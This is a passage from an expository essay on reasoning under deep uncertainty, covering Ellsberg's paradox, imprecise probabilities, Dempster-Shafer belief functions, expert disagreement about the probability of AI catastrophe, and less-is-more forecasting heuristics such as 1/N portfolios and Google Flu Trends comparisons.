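Many people prefer A to B, because they know that 30 balls will win, and D to C, because they know that 60 will. No single credence fits both choices. Someone who prefers A acts as though red is more likely than black. But C and D are A and B with a prize for yellow added to each, so someone who prefers D acts as though black is more likely than red. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which implies that the prize for yellow shouldn't affect either choice, because it is the same within each pair.

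Ellsberg also had a version with two urns. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, while the second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Most people would rather draw from the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. Knight had thought that the man in his own urn example would have to bet as though the chances were even, but Ellsberg's respondents didn't feel they had to.

Some of them changed their minds once they saw the conflict with the axioms, but others thought it over and kept their answers. Savage was one of those who persisted, although he had corrected his answer to Allais's gambles. Ellsberg was reporting conversations about imaginary bets, not a controlled experiment. *Decision under Uncertainty* (Hill, 2018), a survey of the field, reports that later experiments found the same tendency. One exception is that people tend to prefer the unknown urn when the balls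 may have any of ten colours instead of two.

Suspicion could also explain the common choices. If the organiser fills the urn after hearing the bet, he can leave out the black balls when the player picks B and the yellow ones when she picks C. A person with ordinary credences would then choose A and D. But a player can't justify those choices this way if she is sure the contents were settled beforehand and have nothing to do with her choice.

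Ellsberg thought that people were responding not only to the likelihood of winning and the size of the prize, but also to the *ambiguity* of their information. Ambiguity is high when information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, and his examples included the results of research and the performance of a new president. Information about AI catastrophe seems to be all three. Ellsberg treats ambiguity as a matter of degree, whereas Gigerenzer uses the word for situations in which people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities.

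### Sets of probabilities

The player at Ellsberg's urn knows that the probability of drawing red is 1/3, and that black and yellow share the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion. She can use the whole range from 0 to 2/3 for black instead of picking one number. A range or set of probabilities used this way is called an *imprecise probability*.

She then needs a way to choose between bets. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed that a person should work out the expected utility of each option under every probability in the set, note the lowest result, and take the option whose lowest result is highest. This is *maxmin expected utility*. If C is the set of probabilities, the value of an option f is:

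V(f) = min EU_p(f), over all p in C

If utility is proportional to money, the four bets come out as follows.

| Bet | Range of expected winnings | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| A | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| B | $0 to $66.67 | $0 |
| C | $33.33 to $100 | $33.33 |
| D | $66.67 | $66.67 |

The rule ranks A above B and D above C, as most people do. It compares bets by their worst average payoff rather than their worst outcome. Any of the four bets can pay nothing, so a player who considered only the worst outcome would have no preference among them.

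Maxmin keeps Savage's requirement that a person can rank any two options, but gives up the sure-thing principle. The unanimity rule, also known as maximality, keeps the sure-thing principle but gives up this requirement. Under this rule, a person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every probability in the set. Hill says that few people dispute the preferences this rule gives. But it often gives none. For example, it can't rank A and B, because black may be more or less likely than red. Some of its supporters would then stay with the status quo or postpone the decision, while others think that rationality doesn't constrain the choice any further.

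The player could assign probabilities to the possible mixtures of balls, but averaging over them in the ordinary way would again give her a single probability for each color. With equal weight on every mixture, black has a probability of 1/3, and she should be indifferent between A and B. To explain the common choices, economists have to add something to this calculation, such as a penalty for options whose expected value varies a lot between mixtures.

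Sets of probabilities don't help a player who has left out an outcome. If nobody has thought of green balls, every member of the set gives green a probability of zero. Under Gigerenzer's later definition, Ellsberg's urn involves only ambiguity. Gigerenzer objects to using probabilities when people can't list the outcomes, and that objection applies to a set of probabilities as much as to a single one.

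### Soares's coin

Nate Soares, who defends ordinary probabilities, tested maxmin on bets about a coin toss. A friend of his knew only that the chance of heads was between 0.4 and 0.6. Two bets cost 50 cents each, one paying $1.10 on heads and the other $1.10 on tails.

| Offer | If heads has a chance of 0.4 | If heads has a chance of 0.6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | −6 cents | +16 cents | −6 cents |
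| Bet on tails | +16 cents | −6 cents | −6 cents |
| Both bets | +10 cents | +10 cents | +10 cents |

The friend turns down each bet on its own but accepts the pair, which costs $1 and always pays $1.10. No single credence in heads would lead to these choices, because refusing the bet on heads requires a credence below about 0.455 and refusing the bet on tails requires one above about 0.545. Someone with a credence of exactly 0.5 would expect to gain 5 cents from either bet and would accept it.

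An obvious complaint is that the friend misses good bets whenever they don't arrive in pairs. He can answer that they are good only if heads has a chance near one half, which he doesn't know. A more awkward case arises if a fair coin decides which of the two bets he will get, and he has to accept or refuse before it falls. Let p be the chance that the first coin lands heads. His expected gain in cents is:

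½ × (110p − 50) + ½ × (110(1 − p) − 50) = 5

The unknown p cancels out, so he accepts. But suppose he can look at the fair coin first. If it landed on the side that selects the bet on heads, his worst case is a loss of 6 cents, so he refuses. He also refuses if the bet is on tails. Looking therefore turns an expected gain of 5 cents into nothing, and he would pay up to 5 cents not to look. That is strange, because the result of the fair coin is no evidence about the other coin. A person with a single credence who maximises expected utility never has to pay to avoid information of this kind.

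Defenders can reply that he should choose a plan for the whole sequence of events and stick to it. The plan "take whichever bet comes up" guarantees an expected gain of 5 cents, and he can adopt it without covering his eyes. But once the fair coin lands, he has to take a bet that, by his own rule, he should now refuse. He also avoids the problem in this case by behaving like an ordinary Bayesian, since someone with a credence of 0.5 would have followed the same plan.

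Hill describes such sequences of choices as the main point of dispute between Bayesians and their critics. He notes another defence, which concedes that a theory that lets the quality of evidence affect decisions sometimes handles sequences badly, but holds that it may still be worth having. This seems fair, but how much the flaw matters depends on the situation. It matters little to someone who faces one isolated decision, but it might matter a great deal to a government that expects to learn about AI for decades and to revise its policy as it does so.

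Soares concluded that the maxmin rule suits only strange agents. He imagined a tennis match in which one player beats the other 99 times out of 100, but the bettor doesn't know which is which. A bookie offers her 2-to-1 odds on either player. If she gives each player an even chance of winning, she expects to gain 50 cents per dollar staked. Under maxmin, she assumes the worst about each player and refuses both bets, as though choosing a player would make that player the weaker one.

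### Ignorance or caution?

Maxmin is more cautious when the set of probabilities is wider. Suppose a person knows only that the balls in an urn are black or white, and therefore allows black any probability from 0 to 1. Under maxmin, she would rather bet on black from a second urn with one black ball and 99 white ones, because a known 1 percent chance of winning is better than a worst case of 0. Hardly anyone is that cautious. She can avoid this result by using a narrower range, such as 0.4 to 0.6, but nothing she knows about the urn supports that range.

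Hill considers why someone might use a narrow range of probabilities for what an urn contains. She may have further reasons to think the urn is roughly balanced, or she may mind uncertainty less than other people do. We can't tell which from her choices, because under maxmin one person is more averse to uncertainty than another exactly when her set of probabilities contains the other's. This makes ranges awkward for public decisions, where experts are supposed to provide the facts and society the values. An adviser who puts the risk of AI catastrophe between 1 and 30 percent might be reporting the evidence, or might have widened the range because she thinks caution is wise. A minister who then applies a cautious rule could be counting the caution twice.

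A less extreme formula, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. For either of Soares's bets, with weight α on the worst case, this is −6α + 16(1 − α) cents. The result is positive if α is below about 0.73, so a moderately pessimistic person would take the bet. The formula is more flexible, but it still takes the range as given.

Hill prefers to separate a person's beliefs from her caution explicitly. In his approach, her beliefs are a series of ranges, from a narrow one she holds with little confidence to a wide one she holds with great confidence. Her caution determines which range she uses for a given decision, with wider ranges for higher stakes. Suppose she is fairly confident that the chance of heads lies between 0.48 and 0.52, but very confident only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. For one of Soares's bets, she might use the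 narrow range and accept, because her expected gain is at least 2.8 cents. If the stakes were a million times higher, she would use the wide range and decline, because her expected loss could be as high as $60,000.

The idea is sensible, but it gives the least guidance about extinction, where people most want it. Extinction has the highest stakes, so it calls for the widest range, and that range may be too wide to rule out any of the policies under discussion.

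### Belief and plausibility

Another approach, formalized as Dempster–Shafer theory, keeps the evidence for an event separate from the evidence against it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends it to policymakers who want to know about AI catastrophe.

Lohn illustrates belief and plausibility with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The *belief* that a roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have one. The *plausibility* is 4/6, because every side except the two blank ones could have a star. If the person has to name a probability, he might say 1/3, because a third of the sides he has seen have stars. Belief in this sense measures support from evidence, so it differs from a credence. The gap between belief and plausibility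 measures ignorance, and if he had seen all six sides, the three numbers would be the same.

Lohn writes an assessment of AI catastrophe as a triplet [C, N, I] whose values add up to 1. C is the degree of certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is the degree of certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I. The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

The method works well when evidence comes from sources of doubtful reliability. Suppose a witness who is 80 percent reliable accuses a man of murder. Her testimony supports his guilt to degree 0.8, but the other 0.2 is not evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still be right. Lohn would treat AI experts similarly. If an analyst trusts an expert only 30 percent, she can multiply the expert's C and N by 0.3 and assign the rest to ignorance.

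Lohn then combines the estimates of two hypothetical experts, who are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. The result depends on what they meant by the remaining 85 and 80 percent. If they meant ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The combined belief is 1 minus the chance that neither has found good evidence, or 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32. Neither expert has offered evidence of safety, so the plausibility of catastrophe is 1.

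If the experts meant the remaining 0.85 and 0.8 as belief in safety, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the matching entries gives 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.68 for agreement on safety. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's evidence points to catastrophe and the other's to safety. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so belief in catastrophe is 0.03 / 0.71, or 0.042. The engineer Ronald Yager's alternative rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

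| What the remainder means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of safety | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of safety | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of safety, with each expert trusted 30 percent | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |

This is a better argument for asking experts what they mean than for using the formal method, since the same two answers can lead to beliefs that differ by a factor of almost eight. If two experts say 15 and 20 percent, with no ignorance in their triplets, Dempster's rule gives a combined figure of 4 percent, which is lower than either estimate. This is because the rule then gives the same result as Bayes' rule with a prior of 50 percent, so each expert counts as having found evidence against catastrophe. If both had started from a prior of 1 percent and raised their estimates because of separate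 evidence, Bayes' rule would give a combined figure of about 81 percent.

AI experts also tend to read the same papers, so their evidence isn't independent. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging, for such cases. It gives about 17 percent for the two experts with no ignorance, which is between their estimates and looks much more reasonable than 4 percent.

Dempster's rule can give badly wrong results when sources conflict strongly. Suppose one engineer is 99 percent certain that a software bug caused an accident and assigns the remaining 1 percent to sabotage. A second is 99 percent certain that the cause was a hardware fault and also assigns 1 percent to sabotage. Sabotage is the only cause that both consider possible, so the rule raises it to 100 percent. Lohn acknowledges that methods for combining evidence can produce paradoxes and that no single method is always right.

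To act on belief and plausibility, people also need a decision rule. Hill explains that the main rule for belief functions gives the same choices as maxmin with a suitable set of probabilities. A person who used this rule to bet on Lohn's die would pay up to $16.67 for a ticket worth $100 if a star came up. The method therefore has the same difficulties as maxmin, including the odd behaviour with Soares's coin.

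### Turning a triplet into a probability

Policymakers will still ask for a probability, and Lohn gives a formula for getting one from a triplet:

p = C / (C + N)

Lohn applies it to [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which describes an expert who has almost no evidence either way. The result is 0.001 / 0.004, or 0.25. He also says that ignorance here acts as a uniform prior of 0.5, but that is inconsistent with this result. Splitting the ignorance equally between catastrophe and safety would give a probability of 0.001 + 0.498, or 0.499.

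The formula splits the ignorance in the same ratio as the evidence. For the die, this assumes that the three hidden sides resemble the three visible ones, which is a tolerable guess. For the expert, it extends a ratio found in 0.4 percent of the total to the other 99.6 percent.

| Triplet [C, N, I] | C / (C + N) | Ignorance split equally |
|---|---|---|
| [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], the die | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.25 | 0.499 |
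| [0.15, 0, 0.85] | 1 | 0.575 |
| [0, 0, 1] | undefined | 0.5 |

The third row represents Lohn's first expert, assuming the remainder is ignorance. She has modest evidence for catastrophe and none against it, so the formula gives catastrophe as certain.

The choice of formula also affects one of Lohn's more appealing suggestions, that people with very different probabilities may have the same belief. He considers a sceptical group that put the probability of extinction at 0.1 percent and a concerned group that put it at 25 percent. The sceptics could hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both would have a belief of 0.0005 and disagree only about how strong the case for safety is. With an equal split, however, the same triplets give about 25 and 50 percent, so a 250-fold disagreement shrinks to a twofold one. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups held these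 triplets, since nobody asked them for any.

Even without the formula, Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, but also ask how strong the evidence is for it and against it. An expert who says "25 percent, though I have almost nothing to go on" gives different advice from one who says "25 percent, and I doubt that more research would change it". Lohn admits that the new figures would still be attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that forecasters have had more practice with probabilities. He aims more for better communication than for accuracy.

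Risk managers have been slow to adopt such methods. For *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, Kutej and Rass (2026) collected about 370 candidate publications and concluded that probabilistic methods still predominate. They found evidence-based methods well suited to incomplete knowledge, but their use in day-to-day risk management remains limited. They also treat ignorance as a separate condition, in which people don't know the relevant outcomes or mechanisms and can't sensibly specify even a range. Many of the available techniques assume that at least some of the knowledge can be formalized.

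### Knightian norms

People who talk about AI risk often disagree about whether to adjust for what they don't know before giving a number. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023), in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, distinguishes two conventions. Under *inside view norms*, a speaker reports what her own picture of the world implies. Under *Knightian norms*, she first adjusts for the possibility that it is missing things she can't identify.

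One source of ignorance is a missing concept. Ngo imagines someone 200 years ago asking whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023. That person could consider every science they knew of and still not think of computer science. The question itself might also turn out to be a bad one, like asking how much phlogiston weighs.

Ngo describes a typical exchange in which one speaker gives a 90 percent chance of catastrophe. The other replies that nobody can predict the future of a new technology well enough to be that confident. They then argue about what people can know and never discuss the reasons for expecting a catastrophe. Ngo says this kept happening in his own debate with Yudkowsky.

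Ngo suggests that a speaker could say "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive". This describes how she sees the situation, and listeners can discuss it however much they would allow for ignorance. If she gives a figure, such as 90 percent, she can say that it is her inside view, before any such allowance. Ngo thinks the best format is probably "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty", which closely resembles Lohn's triplet. He would estimate Z from things like how long the person has studied the subject and how many of her predictions have come true. He admits that people usually add Z to whichever answer they think doesn't bear the burden of proof. A sceptic may therefore report 20 percent true, 30 percent false and 50 percent unknown as "20 percent", counting the unknown half as false without justification.

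Readers who replied to Ngo raised this problem in another form. Allowing for ignorance lowers an estimate only if the person has an independent reason to think things will turn out well. Suppose someone's model implies a 90 percent chance of catastrophe, and she trusts the model 60 percent. If she would put the chance at 10 percent without the model, her overall estimate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58 percent. But if she thinks a technology is dangerous because nobody understands it, she might put the chance at 90 percent even without the model, and her overall estimate would stay at 90 percent. One reader said that his inability to predict how AI would develop made him more pessimistic.

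Another objected that people often disagree about how to reason, which better wording can't resolve. A more modest way of saying "90 percent" won't persuade someone who thinks society should let people experiment with new technologies unless there is clear evidence of danger. Ngo agreed that there are deep philosophical disagreements, but doubted that they matter much once people discuss the details. His advice seems useful for starting a conversation, but it doesn't help a government choose a number.

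### Do the frameworks ever converge?

A writer in the rationalist community has used Bayes' rule to argue that nobody should expect agreement on a probability of AI catastrophe. He calls a probability *canonical* if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, even if nothing like it has hit before, because astronomers agree on the laws of motion and each new observation narrows the estimate. He argues that probabilities of AI catastrophe are *non-canonical* because people disagree about the mechanism and the evidence so far fits several accounts of it.

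The argument relies on the rule that posterior odds equal prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the evidence than the other. Suppose one group of theories implies a 90 percent chance of catastrophe and another implies 1 percent. A person who finds the first group simpler might favour it by 16 to 1, while someone who thinks in different concepts might favour the second by the same odds. Suppose also that the low-risk theories then predict new evidence twice as well as the high-risk ones.

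| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe before the evidence | 85% | 6% |
| Probability of catastrophe after the evidence | 80% | 4% |

Two people can both follow Bayes' rule correctly and still assign very different probabilities to an AI catastrophe. More evidence may not bring them closer, because they can disagree about what it means. If a new AI model finds thousands of security flaws, one person may see a dangerous capability and raise their probability, while the other sees a tool for making software safer and lowers theirs.

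The writer also argues that some definitions of catastrophe make the problem harder. No finite stretch of history can confirm "the permanent loss of humanity's potential", because humanity might recover later. People who simulate the future would have to choose when to stop waiting for a recovery, and their probabilities would partly reflect that choice.

A critic replied that there is far more relevant evidence than the absence of a catastrophe so far. People know a great deal about algorithms, economics and politics, and both sides constantly appeal to that knowledge. With enough patience, an ideal reasoner might use it to settle the matter. The writer answered that even a large amount of evidence can't settle the matter unless it favors one theory over the other, and that two well-developed theories may both fit everything seen so far.

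The likelihood ratio may stay near 1, but the argument assumes this more than it proves it. Rival accounts of how AI systems acquire goals can make different predictions about tests that researchers can run today, and where they do, the ratio needn't stay near 1. The problem of definition also disappears if the question is whether all humans will be dead by 2100. The argument explains why people who reason well can disagree for a long time, but it doesn't show that they must. The writer himself proposes, as a remedy, that the two sides agree in advance on an observable warning sign and on what each would conclude if it appeared.

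Until they do, one could treat the full range of their estimates as an imprecise probability, which in the example above would run from 4 to 80 percent. That range accurately describes the state of the debate, but it is not what either person believes.

### Indeterminate beliefs

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that a single person may reasonably hold such a range. His example is whether a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. A pause could give safety research time to catch up. It could also lead careful developers to stop while reckless ones continue, or let computing power accumulate so that progress is more sudden when the pause ends. Someone might study all this and still be unable to say that a pause is more likely to reduce the risk than to increase it, less likely, or equally likely. DiGiovanni calls such a belief *indeterminate*.

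An indeterminate belief differs from a credence of exactly 50 percent, which any small piece of evidence would tip to one side. Suppose a person gives some weight to an open letter in favour of a pause, and the number of signatures rises from 34,000 to 40,000. If her credence that a pause would help rather than harm was exactly 50 percent, she should now think it more likely to help. If her credence was a range of 40 to 70 percent, the new signatures might move it to 41 to 71 percent, and she would still be unable to say which is more likely.

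DiGiovanni objects to taking the midpoint of her range, because the midpoint depends on how she sets up the problem. Suppose a pause reduces the risk only if two things go well, and she gives each a chance of between 0.2 and 0.8, whatever happens with the other. Multiplying the two midpoints gives 0.25, but multiplying the ranges first gives 0.04 to 0.64, which has a midpoint of 0.34. She has no evidence that favors either method. DiGiovanni concedes that the endpoints of her range are somewhat arbitrary too. He regards them as a rough picture of a vague state of mind, and thinks a range is still less arbitrary than a single number.

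He also answers Soares's claim that people must have a best guess because every decision is a bet. A person may support a pause for reasons unrelated to its total effect on the risk, such as a duty not to endanger others without their consent. In that case, we can't infer from her choice how likely she thinks a pause is to reduce the risk.

Some people object that precise guesses contain information even on poorly understood subjects. Experienced forecasters of world politics give exact percentages and do better than chance, and they might do worse if they gave wide ranges instead. DiGiovanni accepts that this supports some precision in politics, but he doubts that the same is true for the distant effects of advanced AI, where nobody has a record of successful forecasts and a decision may depend on very small differences in probability.

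The more damaging objection is that indeterminate beliefs permit too much. DiGiovanni adopts the unanimity rule, under which a person may choose any option unless some alternative is better under every probability in her set. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen compares a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria with one that grants wishes to sick children. Bed nets save lives, but they may also affect population growth, and in turn natural resources, technology and the far future. Some ways of weighing these effects will favour granting wishes. For someone who cares equally about everyone who will ever live, the rule then allows giving to either charity, which many people regard as absurd.

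DiGiovanni replies that the absurdity comes from trying to count every consequence until the end of time. The same rule still forbids wandering blindly into traffic, because that is more dangerous than using the pavement under any reasonable set of probabilities. A person can also choose between permitted options on other moral grounds. The reply works better for decisions with near-term consequences than for AI policy, where the long-term effects are often the whole reason for acting. It also allows a person to treat different questions about AI differently. They might reasonably hold a fairly narrow range of probabilities for whether a given model could help an amateur make a weapon, which researchers can test, but have no determinate view on whether a pause would make extinction less likely.

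## When ignoring information improves prediction

Gigerenzer's case for simple rules rests on statistics as well as on doubts about probability. A forecaster with little data can sometimes predict better by ignoring part of it. This can be proved mathematically, and researchers have also found it when comparing simple and complex methods on real data. Whether it is useful for thinking about AI depends on what those comparisons required to show which method predicted better.

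### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose a tutoring programme raises exam scores by an average of 3 points, with a standard deviation of 10 points across schools. An analyst who doesn't know the true average has results from four schools and wants to predict the gain at a fifth. She could use the average of the four, or ignore them and predict no gain.

Let μ be the true average, y the result at the next school, and m her prediction. A different four schools would usually have given her a different m, so let m̄ be the average of m over all the samples she might have drawn. Her error then has three parts:

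y − m = (y − μ) + (μ − m̄) + (m̄ − m)

To find the average squared error, square both sides and average over every possible sample and every possible result at the next school. The cross terms disappear, because y − μ and m̄ − m each average zero and are independent of each other. This leaves:

average of (y − m)² = (m̄ − μ)² + average of (m − m̄)² + average of (y − μ)²

These terms are the squared *bias*, the *variance* and the *noise*. Bias is how far the predictions are off on average, and variance is how much they change from one sample to another. Noise is the variation at the next school that no method can predict.

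The noise is 10², or 100, whatever the analyst does, so only squared bias and variance affect her choice. A guess of zero is always 3 points too low, which gives a squared bias of 9, and it has no variance. The average of four schools has no bias, but its variance is 100/4, or 25, so she does better by ignoring her data. With n schools the variance is 100/n, so she needs at least twelve before the average predicts better than the guess.

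Gigerenzer calls this a less-is-more effect and compares it to darts. Darts clustered tightly just to one side of the bull's-eye can be closer to it, on average, than darts scattered widely around it. He also notes that this is a minimal form of uncertainty, since the population is stable and the samples are random.

Guessing zero works here because the true effect is small. If the programme raised scores by 10 points, guessing zero would give a squared error of 100, while the sample average would still have an expected squared error of 25. With four schools, guessing zero is more accurate on average only if the true effect is less than 5 points in either direction. The analyst doesn't know whether it is, because the effect is what she is collecting data to estimate.

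### How simple rules reduce variance

A method usually has more variance when it estimates more quantities from the same data. A curve with enough adjustable parameters can pass through every past observation, but it then reproduces chance patterns that won't happen again, which statisticians call overfitting.

Some heuristics avoid estimation error by estimating nothing. For example, managers at an airline and a clothing firm assumed that a customer who had bought nothing for nine months would not buy again. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of this rule against a standard statistical model of buying behaviour. The rule misclassified 23 percent of the airline's customers, and the model misclassified 27 percent. For the clothing firm, the figures were 17 percent for the rule and 25 percent for the model. The two tied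 at an online CD shop.

Other heuristics make limited use of data. One, called take-the-best, predicts which of two options scores higher on some measure, such as which of two houses sold for more. The user ranks the clues by how often each has pointed to the right answer when it pointed to either. She then goes down the list and chooses based on the first clue that distinguishes the two houses. If size is at the top of her list and one house is bigger, she picks that house without looking at the number of fireplaces. She also ignores any overlap between clues, which a regression would have to estimate.

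Take-the-best picks the same option as a correctly weighted sum of all the clues when the top clue outweighs all the others combined. With weights of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, for example, the last three add up to only ⅞, so they can never overturn the first. The two methods also agree when one option is at least as good on every clue and better on one. Gigerenzer cites an analysis by Özgür Şimşek of 51 datasets from fields including medicine, ecology and business. In half of them, at least 90 percent of the comparisons met one of these conditions or a related one with the same effect. In those comparisons, take-the-best has no more bias than the weighted sum and may have less variance.

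The 90 percent figure is good evidence that take-the-best rarely does much worse than a weighted sum. It is weaker evidence that the heuristic does better, because some of those comparisons are easy. When one house is ahead on every clue, any method that counts each clue in the right direction will choose it.

### Dividing money equally

The best-known comparison comes from investment. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money among assets for an investor who cares only about the average and variance of the return. His method requires the expected return and variance of every asset, and the covariance of every pair, which measures how their returns move together. This means 350 numbers for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. Equal division, or 1/N, puts the same share into each of N assets and requires none of these numbers.

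DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N, which divides money equally among N assets, with 14 optimising models, several of them designed to cope with errors in the estimates. Using seven sets of monthly returns, they fitted the models to a moving window of past data, typically ten years, and tested the resulting portfolios on later data that they hadn't used for fitting (*out-of-sample prediction*). They measured each portfolio's Sharpe ratio (the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation), the guaranteed return that an investor would find equally attractive, and the amount of trading. None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N.

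*1/N*, an earlier draft of the paper (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal 2006), shows how a small error can ruin an optimal portfolio. Two assets each have an expected return of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. If an investor mistakenly estimates one of the expected returns at 9 percent, Markowitz's method treats the extra point as a real advantage and puts 635 percent of her money into that asset, financed by selling 535 percent of the other short.

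DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated that Markowitz's method would need around 3,000 months (250 years) of returns to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Optimisers are more likely to beat 1/N when there are few assets, a long history of returns, and a true optimum far better than equal division. In the 2006 draft, DeMiguel and colleagues emphasise that they are using 1/N as a benchmark, not recommending it.

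*The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, by Jason Collins, recounts how Gigerenzer made the 500-year figure famous, along with the story that Markowitz split his own retirement savings 50–50. The calculation behind the figure assumes that the market behaves the same way for all 500 years, so in the terms used here it is a problem of risk with too little data. Collins thinks the better reason to trust 1/N is that markets keep changing, so even 500 years of returns might not be enough. This is a different argument from the one the calculation supports.

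Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010) replied in *In Defense of Optimization* that the forecasts were at fault. In one of their examples, given by Collins, the S&P 500 index of American shares had returned −5.66 percent over the five years to February 2009, after the financial crisis, compared with about 3 percent for bonds. No investor would use this as a forecast, because nobody would hold risky shares that she expected to do worse than bonds. When Kritzman and colleagues used longer histories, or even invented but plausible returns, the optimised portfolios beat equal division out of sample. In a 2025 restatement with the same title, they blame "naïve five-year return extrapolations". That isn't quite fair to DeMiguel and colleagues, whose main comparison used ten years.

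Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the comparison in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, using six of the datasets with returns up to 2023. More strategies beat 1/N on at least one dataset than in the original study, but none beat it on all six. The Sharpe ratios for two datasets show how much the ranking of strategies can change.

| Strategy | 11 industry and market portfolios | 24 portfolios built from share characteristics |
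|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Markowitz's method | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| A Bayesian model that combines data with a theory of prices | 0.34 | −0.01 |

Equal division came second both times. An investor could have done much better, but only by knowing in advance which model suited which dataset. The comparison also depends on the measure used. On the 24 portfolios, Markowitz's method had the higher Sharpe ratio but the lower guaranteed-equivalent return.

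The choice of dataset may also explain some of the published results in which optimisation beats 1/N. Li tested 13 methods reputed to beat 1/N on 6,000 datasets sampled from American shares, and found that they did significantly better than 1/N in at most 10 percent of the datasets. However, Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, find that an investor with even modest forecasting ability gains substantially from optimising. As a compromise, Lassance, Vanderveken and Vrins (2025), in *Optimal Portfolio Size under Parameter Uncertainty*, propose first choosing how many assets to include, so that there are fewer numbers to estimate, and then optimising over those assets. The resulting portfolios outperform those that the same methods produce from every available asset.

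The equal-division rule also requires the user to decide what to count. Collins asks what N should be for someone choosing among two bonds and three shares. An investor who counts five assets puts 60 percent into shares, but one who counts two classes of asset puts in 50 percent. The person who gave equal probabilities to different futures had the same problem, because his answer changed each time he divided them differently. Gigerenzer acknowledges that the size of N is an open question, as is when and where the rule works.

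### Last week's flu figure

Google Flu Trends used internet searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu. Google's engineers picked 45 variables from 50 million search queries. The model did well at first, but its data came from years when flu arrived in winter, and it missed the swine flu outbreak in the summer of 2009. Google then raised the number of variables to about 160. The new version's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks between 2011 and 2013, perhaps partly because news reports made healthy people search for symptoms. Google closed the service in 2015.

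Katsikopoulos, Gigerenzer and colleagues compared it with a rule that has no adjustable parameters and predicts that this week's share will equal the latest official one. They used every week for which Google's estimates exist, from March 2007 to August 2015. They also tested a two-parameter regression that used the same official figure. The table gives the average size of the error in percentage points.

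| Method | Using final official figures | Using figures as first released |
|---|---|---|
| Latest official figure | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Regression on that figure | About the same | 0.24 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The right-hand column is the more realistic test, because officials revise the figures later and a forecaster at the time would have had only the first version, which is missing for some weeks. The simple rule still easily beats Google there, but a regression on the same figure has a slightly smaller average error than the rule. So most of the rule's advantage over Google probably came from using last week's official count instead of searches, and little of it from having no parameters.

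Simplicity alone wasn't enough. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tried predicting that each week would repeat the same week of the previous year. This rule is just as simple, but its average error was 0.73, almost twice Google's.

In a commentary on the study, the Oxford economist Jennifer Castle (2021) argues that the rule succeeded because it adapts quickly. Suppose observations scatter around a stable average with a standard deviation of 10. A forecaster who predicts that the next observation will match the latest one has an average squared error of 200, because the noise in the old observation adds to the noise in the new one. A forecaster who uses a long-run average has an error of little more than 100. Now suppose the true average jumps by 20 and neither of them notices. The second forecaster is off by an extra 20 every time, and her average squared error rises to about 500 until she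 finds out. The first makes one bad forecast and then returns to 200. This advantage comes from adapting quickly rather than from being simple, so a complex model that adapts as quickly could have it too.

Castle adds that the latest-figure rule "cannot hope to forecast" an epidemic growing exponentially. If cases double every week, it forecasts half the actual number. In their *Reply to commentaries* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues test a rule that adds the latest change to the latest figure. In the same epidemic, its forecasts would be a quarter too low. For flu, this rule had a slightly smaller average error than the original rule but a larger average percentage error. Anyone who extrapolates a trend in AI, where many quantities have grown exponentially, must also choose what to assume will stay the same.

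### Competitions with thousands of series

Ben Taieb and Taylor object in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting* that a single series of flu figures can't show which kind of method is generally better. For a long time, broader comparisons favoured simple methods. In 1979 the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and a colleague found that simple methods beat complex ones across 111 data series. A later review of 97 comparisons found that complexity raised forecast error by 27 percent on average.

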